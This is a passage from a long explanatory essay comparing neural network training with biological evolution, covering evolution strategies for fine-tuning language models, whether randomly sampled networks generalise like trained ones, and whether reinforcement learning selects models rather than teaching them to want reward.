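| Which slope it follows | The slope of the loss | The slope of the logarithm of mean fitness |
| What scales the step | βσ²/2 | Inherited variation already in the population |
| Assumptions about variation | Mutations are independent, equally likely in either direction, and so small that the loss changes in a straight line | Many genes each have a small effect, and traits have a normal distribution |
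| Assumptions about selection | The same weights always give the same loss | Selection is weak compared with the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction |
| For predictions over many steps | The loss stays the same | The population is very large, and both selection and the pattern of inherited variation stay the same |

Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder’s and Lande’s Equations*, points out that the assumption of a normal distribution has to hold for the parents' genetic values, which nobody can observe directly. If a trait's distribution is lopsided, its average can move even where the slope is zero, as *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* shows for populations close to their best trait value.

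### The cost of not knowing the slope

Whitelam and colleagues tested networks with at most a few thousand weights. To see what happens with billions, it helps to look at evolution strategies, a family of methods that goes back to the 1960s. The modern version makes N copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores every copy on the task. It then standardises the scores, which means subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, and moves the original model by

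α × average of (standardised score × noise)

where α sets the size of the step. The original therefore moves towards the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in copies that scored below it. The program then discards the copies and makes new ones.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of this movement is useful. In a model with d weights, the noise in each copy has one part along the gradient, u, and d − 1 parts at right angles to it. If the score changes linearly with the weights, only u affects it. The standardised score is then u, so each copy contributes u × u in the useful direction. This averages 1, and the useful part of the step comes to α.

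In each sideways direction, a copy contributes u times an unrelated random number. These products average zero, but with only N copies they don't cancel completely, and what remains has a typical size of 1/√N. Adding up d − 1 such directions by Pythagoras' theorem gives a total of

sideways part ÷ useful part = √((d − 1)/N)

For a model with 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways part is about 15,000 times as large as the useful part. To make them equal in size, the program would have to test 7 billion copies at every step.

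The sideways movement occurs in practice. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained models with 3.2 and 4 billion weights for 500 steps, using 30 copies at each step. The squared distance from the starting weights grew in proportion to the number of steps, as it would in a random walk, but it didn't under reinforcement learning. The steps of a random walk partly cancel out, however. If the useful direction stayed the same for 500 steps, useful movement would grow 500-fold and sideways movement only about 22-fold, reducing the ratio of sideways to useful movement from 15,000 to about 700.

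Backpropagation avoids this problem because it uses the values inside the network to calculate every slope in one backward pass. Testing a mutated copy produces only a score, which doesn't show which of the billions of changes helped.

Backpropagation works only if every part of the network has a usable slope. Evolution strategies need only a score, so they also work on systems whose output changes in jumps.

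### Fine-tuning with thirty copies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to adjust every weight in pretrained large language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, although the ratio alone would suggest that the method had no hope of working on such models. They used 30 copies, whereas earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for models with a few million weights at most.

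Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, and gave each method the same number of attempts at training puzzles. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

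| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues searched for good settings for each reinforcement learning run but used one fixed group of settings for evolution strategies, so the choice of settings didn't favour evolution strategies. Countdown does seem to be an unusually favourable task for them. In *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same laboratory, the two approaches usually did about equally well on school maths problems when a model had two tries at each. Evolution strategies did better with more tries, because reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of answers the models gave. This pattern held on harder problems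 for models of up to 32 billion weights.

It is less clear whether the random movement damages other abilities. According to one report, evolution strategies make larger changes than GRPO, change more of the weights, and cause forgetting. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence for forgetting comes from one model, one training task, a small training set and a single test of other abilities, so the model may simply have overfitted.

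Evolution strategies can compete here partly because reinforcement learning also gets little information. Each attempt at a puzzle earns a single score, which doesn't show which tokens made the difference. So reinforcement learning also has to work by trial and error, but it tries different answers, while evolution strategies try different weights.

### Pretraining without backpropagation

Pretraining is a harder test because backpropagation can learn from every token. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more efficient way to run many copies of a model at once. It builds each copy's noise from two tables of random numbers, both much smaller than the weight table, instead of drawing separate noise for every weight. A graphics processor can then do most of the arithmetic once for the whole population. The sum of the changes over many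 copies still adjusts every weight independently.

They used this to train a small language model from scratch. Its weights were whole numbers between −127 and 127, a format poorly suited to backpropagation. They varied the population from two copies to 1,048,576. The largest population reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, which is the average amount of information needed to identify each character using the model's predictions. A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by backpropagation on equally large batches, reached 3.58.

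The mutating model performed better, but it used about 180 times as much processor time. The two models also had different designs, and the transformer learned by plain SGD, without the refinements most developers use. The result shows that evolution strategies can pretrain a language model, but not that they are a practical replacement for backpropagation. With only two copies, the model did much worse. With a million, the ratio of sideways to useful movement would be only about three even if the model had ten million weights, a high estimate for its size. Nobody could afford to run a proportionally large population for a model with billions of weights.

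Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, as networks grow, an evolution-strategies step approaches the true gradient only if the noise scale σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. The noise has to shrink because changing more weights by the same amount adds up to a longer jump. For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, while the usual setting in the fine-tuning work is 0.001. The proof concerns a limit and doesn't give an exact threshold for any one model, but a setting about 80 times larger suggests that the mutations in fine-tuning are too large for the equivalence to apply.

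### A better parent from worse offspring

Dailey and colleagues found direct evidence of this. If the score changed in a straight line over the size of a mutation, about half of the mutated copies would beat the original, called the parent. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, scoring the parent and 30 copies at each step. At the start, a good share of the copies beat the parent. Partway through, that share fell to zero and mostly stayed there, yet the parent kept improving. The same happened with a different language model and with a network of 60,000 weights that learned to read handwritten digits. The effect was strongest when every step used the same training problems.

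The copies do worse because training has brought the parent to a point where the score curves downwards in many directions, so almost any large random jump lowers the score. But with billions of weights, the jumps all have nearly the same length. With 7 billion, their lengths typically differ by less than 0.001%. If the curvature is spread over many directions, every copy loses about the same amount, and subtracting the average score removes that loss. The remaining differences still show which jumps pointed in a better direction.

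Averaging also makes the step shorter than the jumps, by a factor of about 11 with the settings that Dailey and colleagues used (σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and 30 copies). The loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the step loses only about 1/120 as much as a copy does. But it keeps half the useful movement of a typical copy. Suppose the parent scores 50, each copy loses 10 points to curvature, and moving in a better or worse direction typically adds or subtracts 1 point.

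| | Effect of curvature | Effect of direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average copy | −10 | 0 | 40 |
| Best of 30 copies | −10 | About +2 | 42 |
| Parent after the step | −0.08 | +0.5 | 50.4 |

Every copy is far worse than the parent, but the parent still gains.

Several experiments support this account. Dailey and colleagues tested jumps of different lengths along 300 random directions. Directions that did relatively well over short distances tended to do relatively well over long ones, even where every long jump was worse than not moving. Shorter jumps produced more copies that beat the parent but slowed training, because tiny weight changes flip some answers more or less at random and obscure the signal. Increasing the number of copies beyond about 30 made the step shorter without making it more useful. This answers the question that Qiu and colleagues left open. A population of 30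 makes the sideways movement short enough to do little harm, even though it doesn't give an accurate gradient.

Evolution strategies work differently from selection of the fittest. All 30 copies were worse than their parent, so a procedure that keeps only improvements would have rejected them and stopped. A genetic algorithm, which builds each generation from the best members of the last, would have had to build from these worse copies unless it also kept the parent. Evolution strategies keep none of the copies and use them only as measurements. The bad copies are as useful as the good ones because the parent moves away from them. When Dailey and colleagues moved the parent the same distance as in a normal step, but only towards the best of the 30 copies, it improved less.

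In their own analysis, the step points along the gradient on average and the rest is noise, so it seems too strong to call the result a paradigm shift and a mechanism different from gradient descent, as they do. They do show that the method can work with far larger jumps and far fewer copies than measuring the gradient accurately would require.

The model that improves is more like the average of a biological population, which Lande's equation describes, than like a parent. Kopp and Matuszewski note that variation around the average lowers a population's mean fitness when selection favours intermediate traits. With enough traits, nearly every individual could be less fit than an imaginary individual with the average value of every trait, and the average could still improve. No such individual exists in nature, so the next generation has to come from real individuals. An engineer can calculate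 the average, keep it as a working model and discard the population.

### What the equivalence leaves out

In a real population, individuals compete and luck matters. Whitelam and colleagues exclude procedures in which members of a population exchange information, because these don't reduce to simple gradient descent. Lande's equation does cover populations, but it predicts the expected change in a very large one. In small populations, chance also alters which traits vary together, and Mallard and colleagues point out that nobody can predict those alterations from the slope of fitness.

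The network result also leaves out sexual reproduction. When the computer mutates every weight at once, it keeps or rejects all the changes together, so a helpful change to one weight can be lost because of harmful changes to others. Recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes in their offspring, can separate a good mutation from harmful ones and bring together good mutations that arose in different individuals. Lande's equation relies on this reshuffling to keep traits close to a normal distribution, but it doesn't track particular combinations of genes.

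Genes also come in distinct variants, since each position in the genome holds one of four letters, whereas a weight can change by 0.001. Evolution looks smooth in Lande's equation only because the small effects of many genes add up. The approximation fails when a single mutation has a large effect, such as making an insect resistant to a pesticide. Kopp and Matuszewski leave such cases out of their review. A large mutation can also move an organism or a network past a region of poor performance to a better one, which a small step downhill in loss can't do.

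Finally, the network result assumes a fixed loss, whereas the traits that suit an animal change with the climate and with the other species around it. Kopp and Matuszewski explain that when the best value of a trait moves steadily, the population lags further behind until selection is strong enough to make it evolve at the same speed. The lag then stays constant. They judge that populations can rarely sustain genetic change faster than about a tenth of a standard deviation per generation. If the environment moves too fast, the population dies out, often while it is still adapting and still has plenty of inherited variation. This can happen because selection requires only that some individuals do better than others, even if all of them do too badly to sustain the population. An engineer can discard thirty failed copies of a network and lose only some computing time, but a species whose offspring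 all do badly may not get another generation.

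## Would randomly sampled networks generalise as well as trained ones?

Gradient descent and mutation with selection both improve a network step by step. In guess and check, a computer draws random weights for the whole network, tests it on the training data, and starts again from scratch until a network gets every example right. This is far too slow for practical use. But if networks found this way did as well on new data as trained ones, the path that gradient descent takes through the weights couldn't be the reason trained networks generalise. Any resemblance between that path and evolution, or learning in a brain, would then explain little about generalisation.

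### Why generalisation is a puzzle

Large networks often have far more weights than training examples, so a huge number of weight settings fit the data perfectly. Many of those settings fail on new data. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) studied an image classifier with more than 10,000 weights and at most 32 training images. Their slides about the work point out that the network can get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong. Networks can also memorise a large set of photographs with random labels, where there is nothing to generalise. Yet ordinary training on correct labels usually produces a network that works on new images.

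Many researchers think trained networks generalise because SGD has an inductive bias that leads it to good settings of the weights among the many that fit the training data. According to the volume hypothesis, settings that generalise well instead take up most of the space of weights that fit the data, so almost any search would find one. These settings can be spread across many small regions, as Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) explain in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*.

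### Counting the weights behind each rule

A network of one unit is small enough for us to check every setting. Suppose it predicts whether a meal will make a certain person ill. One input is 1 if the meal contains nuts and 0 if not, and the other does the same for milk. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the two products and a third adjustable number, b, and predicts illness if the total is above zero. If each of the three numbers can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings, which produce 13 different rules.

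| Rule | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| Never ill | 12 |
| Always ill | 4 |
| Each of 11 other rules, such as "ill only after nuts and milk together" | 1 |

"Never ill" is common because most of the numbers can vary without changing the result. When b is −1, eight of the nine combinations of w₁ and w₂ produce it. "Ill only after nuts and milk together" requires all three numbers to have specific values. This tendency of random weights to produce simple functions is called simplicity bias.

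Now suppose the training data are three meals, one with neither ingredient, one with only nuts and one with only milk, and the person was fine each time. Thirteen settings fit, and 12 of them predict that the person will also be fine after nuts and milk together. Guess and check would therefore make that prediction 12 times out of 13, although the data don't rule out the opposite. Counting rules instead of settings would give a different answer, because only two rules fit and they disagree about the fourth meal. (Arguments that count the goals an AI system might have face the same choice of what to count.)

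The 12 settings generalise well if the person has no allergies, but not if the person reacts only to the combination. For this reason, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) treats simplicity bias as the more basic idea. Simplicity bias depends only on the network and how we draw its weights, whereas the volume hypothesis also depends on the correct answers for cases outside the training data. The volume hypothesis can hold in practice only if real tasks tend to have answers that are simple for the network.

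Simplicity bias also explains how a network can generalise with far more weights than examples. Suppose a share p of all weight settings produces the true rule. Guess and check needs at most 1/p guesses on average, because it stops when it reaches the true rule, if not before. A rule that is wrong in 10% of cases has a chance of 0.9ⁿ of getting n random examples right. So the chance that guess and check ends with a rule at least that bad is no more than

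0.9ⁿ ÷ p

If p is one in a million, 200 examples bring this below one in a thousand. If p is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, about 2,250 examples are enough, although the search would never finish. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. Pakman and colleagues trace this kind of argument to two papers from 2024, one by Berchenko and one by Buzaglo and colleagues. The argument shows that guess and check can generalise if the true rule is common enough among random networks, but it doesn't show that the rules of real tasks are that common.

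### Does SGD find the functions that random sampling would?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on larger networks. They used only yes-or-no classification, and counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on a fixed test set, even if their weights differed. In each experiment they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting weights. They usually stopped training each one as soon as it got the whole training set right, and counted how often each function appeared.

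They couldn't get the matching counts by sampling random networks, because almost none would fit the training data. Instead, they used a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of random networks with infinitely wide layers, to estimate how likely each function would be among random networks that fit.

The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several network designs and several variants of SGD, on data that included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. Under random sampling, some functions that fit the training data were hundreds of orders of magnitude more likely than others, and the most likely ones were simple and made few errors on the test set. SGD mostly found functions from this small group. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise mainly because of how weights map to functions, and that SGD is responsible only for smaller differences.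 Changing the batch size, for example, shifted the probabilities slightly.

Their comparison assumes that the formula is accurate for real networks. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that it requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. Agreement over such a wide range can also hide important differences. If SGD found the best functions ten times as often as random sampling would, the points on a graph covering a hundred orders of magnitude would barely move, but average accuracy could rise considerably.

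### Guess and check on images

Chiang and colleagues sampled networks by drawing each weight at random between −1 and 1. The networks used a version of LeNet, an early design for reading digits, and had to separate two classes, such as two digits or two kinds of object. They were tested on at most 32 training images, because a classifier that guessed by coin toss would need about four billion tries to label 32 correctly. The networks that labelled all their training images correctly were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by SGD.

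For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other methods that don't calculate slopes, such as one that changes a single weight at a time. These also generalised about as well as SGD. In the slides, they acknowledge that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis, because the methods improve the weights gradually instead of sampling them at random.

A more damaging detail in the slides is that Chiang and colleagues compared networks only with others that had a similar loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. They write that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most networks found by guess and check have a higher loss. But the volume hypothesis is about all networks that fit the training data, so if most of the volume contains networks with a high loss and mediocre accuracy, a typical random network will be worse than a trained one.

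Peleg and Hein found another problem. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from the same large random weights that they used for guess and check. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 2,000 networks for each method, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Correct on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from Chiang and colleagues' starting weights | 83.6% |
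| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Large starting weights make SGD stop learning too early. In this kind of network, multiplying all the weights in a layer by ten multiplies the final scores by ten. This leaves every label unchanged, because the same class still has the higher score, but it changes the loss a lot. If the right class leads by a margin m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope with respect to the margin has size 1/(1 + e^m). The slope falls from about 0.27 at a margin of 1 to about 0.00005 at a margin of 10, where the updates almost stop. A network with large weights can reach that point while its boundary between the two classes is still very close to some of the training images. Standard starting weights are smaller, so SGD keeps updating them and moves the boundary further away. Smaller weights don't help guess and check, because scaling a layer doesn't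 change which networks pass.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had already found. These networks classified every training image correctly, yet further training made almost all of them more accurate on new images. So better networks existed among those that fit the data, but random sampling seldom found them. This contradicts the volume hypothesis, at least with so few examples.

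### Wide networks and deep ones

Adding weights to a network often improves it, and the two sides disagree about why. If the reason is that good settings of the weights fill more of the space, guess and check should improve too. Peleg and Hein found that widening the layers helped SGD but made almost no difference to guess and check. Widening also didn't change the chance that a random network would fit the training data. Adding layers made guess and check worse, while SGD got worse or stayed about the same. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm from depth comes from the design of the network. They don't claim that depth does harm when there is more data.

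Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that making a network wider can make guess and check generalise worse. Their proof concerns matrix factorisation, a simplified task in which a network must reconstruct a table of numbers from limited information. Each layer is a table of weights, and the network multiplies these tables together to produce its answer.

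Suppose the table has two rows and two columns. The top row is 2 and 4, the bottom row starts with 3, and the last number is missing. A network with two layers and a single middle unit can only produce tables in which each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. This means the second column must be a fixed multiple of the first. The top row shows that the multiple is 2, so the missing number must be 6. Any random network of this kind that fits the three known numbers also gets the fourth one right.

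In a very wide network, each entry is a sum of many such products, one for each middle unit. With random weights, the entries become practically independent, so fitting three of them gives no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved that the accuracy of guess and check falls to chance as width increases, even where gradient descent generalises well. Depth has the opposite effect, because multiplying many random tables together tends to produce a table dominated by a single pattern, much like the one with a single middle unit. Deeper networks therefore favour simple answers.

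This seems to contradict Mingard and colleagues, whose formula for infinitely wide networks predicted good generalisation. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Two similar images produce similar outputs even in an infinitely wide random network, so fitting one helps with the other. The entries of a table don't resemble each other in this way. The proof also conflicts with Peleg and Hein's result about depth, so the effect of a network's shape on guess and check seems to depend on the task.

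### Does the difference shrink with more data?

A 2026 study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues supported the volume hypothesis. They used a method from physics to estimate how much of the weight space corresponds to each level of accuracy. In many of their models, networks with a low training loss usually did about as well on new data as carefully trained ones, or better. They used much larger training sets than Peleg and Hein, which suggested the answer might depend on the amount of data.

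Pakman and colleagues therefore tested sizes in between. They allowed each weight to be only +1 or −1, which turns volume into a matter of counting. Their smallest network had about 76,000 weights and so 2 to the power of 76,000 possible settings. To estimate how many of these had each combination of training and test accuracy, they used a random walk:

1. The program flips a few weights at random and measures both accuracies.
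2. If the new combination seems rarer than the old one, it accepts the change. If the new combination seems more common, it accepts with a probability equal to the old estimate divided by the new one.
3. It raises its estimate for the combination where it ends up, which makes it less likely to return there.

Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours.

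They found the most common test accuracy among networks that got every training example right, and compared it with the test accuracy reached by gradient descent. The networks sorted either handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, or small pictures of clothing into ten categories. These are the percentages of test images that the smallest network got right.

| Training examples | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
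|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

On digits, gradient descent's advantage fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. It also fell for a wider network and a deeper one as the number of examples rose from 30 to 600, although in some tests of the deeper network it grew again between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias matters most when data are scarce and that network design matters more as data increase. With more examples, the networks that fit the examples also became more alike in accuracy.

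The trend looks weaker if we count errors. With 30 examples, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors on digits as gradient descent did. With 600, it made 2.2 times as many, so its relative disadvantage grew. On clothing, the ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. The gap in accuracy on digits may have narrowed partly because neither method can score above 100%.

These networks are also small, and their weights can only be −1 or +1. Gradient descent normally changes weights gradually, so Pakman and colleagues had to use an adapted version, which may work less well than the usual method does on ordinary weights. And 600 examples is very few by current standards. The results fit the idea that, given enough data, random networks would catch up with trained ones, but nobody has shown that the trend continues to the sizes people use in practice.

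### Random guesses around a pretrained model

Nobody could find a working language model by drawing all its weights at random, but Gan and Isola (2026) showed in *Neural Thickets* that random guessing can improve a pretrained model. They made 5,000 copies of a model, added small random changes to all the weights of each, and scored the copies on practice problems. They then kept the 50 best and had them vote on the answer to each new problem. This method makes only one round of guesses, whereas evolution strategies combine the copies into a better model and start again from there.

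For models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies with the same amount of training computation. The tasks included maths, programming, story writing and chemistry. Gan and Isola think that large pretrained models lie in a "thicket" of specialists, each of which can be reached by a small change to the weights. In tests of models with up to 32 billion weights, random changes were more likely to improve performance in larger models, and the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others.

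Gan and Isola also found that the method achieved almost nothing without pretraining. Random guesses near the model's weights were useful only after gradient descent had brought those weights to a good region. Some of the improvement was superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a model with 3 billion weights gained 19.0 percentage points from putting answers it already had right into the required format, and 12.3 points from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

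Voting gave the method a further advantage in the main comparison, because the models trained by PPO and GRPO had only one try at each question. Voting improved those models too. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain remains without voting. On the number puzzle Countdown, a model with 3 billion weights solved 15.5% of problems before any changes. The best of 1,000 randomly changed copies solved 18.9% on its own, while the top 20 voting together solved 50.1%.

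Cendra and colleagues then replaced random guessing with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to choose the next copy to test. In most of their comparisons of single models, 200 guided tries did at least as well as 1,000 random ones, so a better search needs fewer tries even near pretrained weights. But it can also find copies that do well on the practice problems only by luck. On a harder set of maths problems, the guided search produced models that scored higher than the unchanged model on the practice problems but slightly lower on the test.

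In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues questioned whether the thicket was needed to explain the gains, in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They left the weights unchanged and altered only the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Each "copy" had its own set of random numbers, one for each token, and added the same set to the scores at every step, so it slightly favoured some tokens over others. They then selected the best copies and let them vote as before. The figures are for a model with 7 billion weights on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems.

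| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 63.3% |
| Random changes to the weights, 1,000 copies | 74.7% |
| Random changes to the token scores, 1,000 copies | 81.3% |
| Voting among ordinary random answers, with no selection | 77.7% |

With 5,000 copies, random changes to the weights reached 80.7%, so varied answers, selection and voting can produce most of the gain without any specialists near the original weights. Dufour and colleagues found that strong models often needed only varied answers and voting, while weaker models also benefited from selecting good copies. They don't rule out nearby specialists, and their language models had at most 7 billion weights.

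Research on fine-tuning suggests why small changes to a model can have large effects. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained a single list of numbers for each layer of a model and added it to that layer's output for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. A standard fine-tuning method with about a hundred times as many adjustable numbers reached 74.5%. Since the added numbers were always the same, any difference between the answers to two questions had to come from computation the model could already do. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models acquire the skill in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly brings it out.

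They explain the thicket in the same way, saying that a random change helps if it pushes the model into a region where it uses a skill it already has. When they repeated the random search with 300 copies, it found copies that did better on GSM8K for 12 of the 18 models. They also tested nine other behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, and measured how wide a range of pushes would produce each one. The random search never succeeded for the narrowest quarter of these ranges, and succeeded 17% of the time for the widest quarter.

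*Neural Thickets* provides little evidence about whether random networks generalise, because its random guesses all started from weights that gradient descent had already trained on trillions of tokens.

### Evolution and the most common forms

Biologists similarly ask whether a form is common because selection favoured it or because mutation produces it more often than the alternatives. This is easier to study in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, because computers can predict the basic shape a strand will fold into. The 1.1 trillion or so possible sequences of 20 letters fold into only about 11,000 shapes. Some of these shapes have vastly more sequences than others, just as "never ill" has 12 times as many settings as "ill only after nuts and milk together".

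Steffen Schaper and Ard Louis called the consequence "the arrival of the frequent" in 2014. Suppose a useful shape appears once in every thousand births and a better one appears once in a billion. In a population with 10,000 births per generation, the useful shape appears ten times a generation and the better one about once in 100,000 generations. The common shape will probably take over long before the better one appears, because selection can act only on forms that already exist.

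In 2022 Iain Johnston, Kamaludin Dingle, Louis and colleagues argued that this helps explain why simple and symmetrical structures are so common in biology. A structure that repeats one part needs fewer instructions, so more genetic sequences will produce it. They found this bias in RNA and in clusters of proteins. The RNA shapes found in nature also tend to be those that random sequences produce most often. Louis also worked with Mingard, and the two lines of work share an approach, with sequences in place of weights and shapes in place of functions.

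Selection still matters despite this evidence. Two RNA strands with the same basic shape can do very different jobs, and selection determines which sequences survive. Symmetrical proteins may also be more stable, in which case selection and mutation would favour the same forms. The parallel doesn't make training more like evolution than like learning, because any search tends to find common results before rare ones, even guess and check, which uses neither inheritance nor slopes.

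### How much comes from the search?

We can get a rough answer by comparing how much random and trained networks improve on chance. In Peleg and Hein's test with two digits, guessing would give 50% accuracy, random networks that fit the training data got 82.8%, and trained ones got 96.3%. Random sampling therefore achieved 71% of the trained networks' improvement over chance. In Pakman and colleagues' test with ten digits, the share was 38% with 30 examples and 83% with 600. So once a small network has a few hundred examples, most of its ability to generalise seems to come from the functions that its design makes likely.

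The search still matters. In the test with two digits, it cut errors from 17.2% to 3.7%. It is also the only practical way to find a network that fits at all. A classifier that guessed at random among ten categories would label 600 images correctly about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries. Simplicity bias improves those odds enormously, but Pakman and colleagues still couldn't draw enough random networks to measure their accuracy, so they had to estimate it.

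The space also depends on the search, because engineers have kept the network designs that train well by gradient descent and dropped the others. Part of the design's apparent contribution in these experiments therefore comes from decades of trial and error by people. Nobody knows how much the space and the search each contribute to generalisation in language models. The evidence from larger training sets and the argument from simplicity both suggest that the space matters a great deal, but the largest direct comparisons with random networks involve about 150,000 weights and 600 examples.

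## Does a model learn from reward, or does reward select the model?

In the example about nuts and milk, two rules fitted every meal in the training data but gave different answers for a meal the person hadn't eaten. Reinforcement learning can leave the same ambiguity about goals, because several goals may lead to identical reward during training but different behaviour afterwards. People often assume that a model trained on reward will want reward. On a rival view, reward only determines which weights training produces, so a model need not want reward or even know about it.

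### A hundred dogs and no biscuits

Sam Ringer argued for the rival view, that reward selects the model, in a short essay in December 2022. In the most common kind of reinforcement learning, the training program uses the score for an attempt to change the weights, but the model never receives that score as input. Ringer suggests that if the model were conscious, it would wake with no memories, act for a while, black out, and wake again slightly changed. He compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, although none has ever been given a biscuit as a reward.

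Ringer concludes that we shouldn't assume a trained model wants reward. We also shouldn't assume it has goals at all, because it will pursue a goal only if training favoured weights that make it do so. How far we can trust the breeding analogy depends on what happens in a single update.

### One step of reinforcement learning

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and researchers call the basic way of training one policy gradient. After each action, every weight changes by

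learning rate × reward × slope

where the slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with that weight.

Suppose a program with one weight, w, controls a simulated dog. On the command "sit", the dog sits with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and otherwise stands. If w is −1, p is about 0.27. The slope of the log-probability of the dog's action with respect to w is 1 − p, or 0.73, if it sits, and −p, or −0.27, if it stands. Sitting earns a reward of 1 and standing earns 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, sitting raises w by 0.5 × 1 × 0.73 = 0.37, and the chance of sitting next time rises from 27% to 35%. Standing leaves w unchanged because its reward is 0.

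Most methods first subtract the reward they expected, which here is 0.27. A sit then counts as +0.73 and a stand as −0.27.

| What the dog does | How often | Change in w, using the reward | Change in w, using reward minus expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sits | 27% | +0.37 | +0.27 |
| Stands | 73% | 0 | +0.04 |
| Average | | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Standing now raises w too, because it did worse than expected, so the rule makes it less likely. The average change is the same in both columns and equals the learning rate times the slope of the expected reward. Subtracting the expectation only makes individual updates less noisy.

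Some of this does look like selection. The dog's actions vary at random, the score doesn't show what would have been better, and the actions that scored well become more common. With one refinement, the natural gradient, even the formula is the same. The chance of sitting then rises by about

learning rate × p × (1 − p)

per step, which is also how fast a gene variant spreads if we replace the learning rate with the variant's advantage. In the earlier example, a variant with a 10% advantage went from 1% of the population to about 1.1% in a generation. A learning rate of 0.1 would do the same for an action that the dog takes 1% of the time.

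But the competition is between one dog's possible actions, not between different dogs. In a larger network, backpropagation also computes how much each weight contributed to the action, whereas a breeder can succeed without knowing anything about a dog's brain. A closer analogy would be a surgeon who records one dog's brain activity as the dog responds to the command, then adjusts the connections that led it to sit.

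The simulated dog also affects its own training. Once it sits more often, more of its later experience comes from sitting, and it can't be rewarded for an action it never tries. Animals influence what they learn in the same way. Ringer is right that the reward stays outside the model, but the process is more like one animal's trial and error than the breeding story suggests.

### Dopamine and the real dog

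"Reward minus expectation" has a well-known counterpart in the brain. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning that a signal, such as a light, meant fruit juice was coming. The firing followed a quantity called the reward prediction error:

reward now + reward still expected − reward expected a moment ago

If the juice is worth 1, a monkey that hasn't learned that the light signals juice has a prediction error of 0 at the light and +1 at the juice. Once it has learned, the error is +1 at the light, which it didn't expect, and 1 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice fails to come, the error is −1, and the neurons briefly fire less than usual.

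Dopamine also changes synapses. In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found that in slices of mouse striatum, the tiny outgrowths where synapses form grew only if dopamine arrived between 0.3 and 2 seconds after a signal from another cell. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed that dopamine can cause learning in living rats. Rats that already expect sugar after a tone learn little about a light added to the tone, because the sugar doesn't surprise them. When the researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the light.

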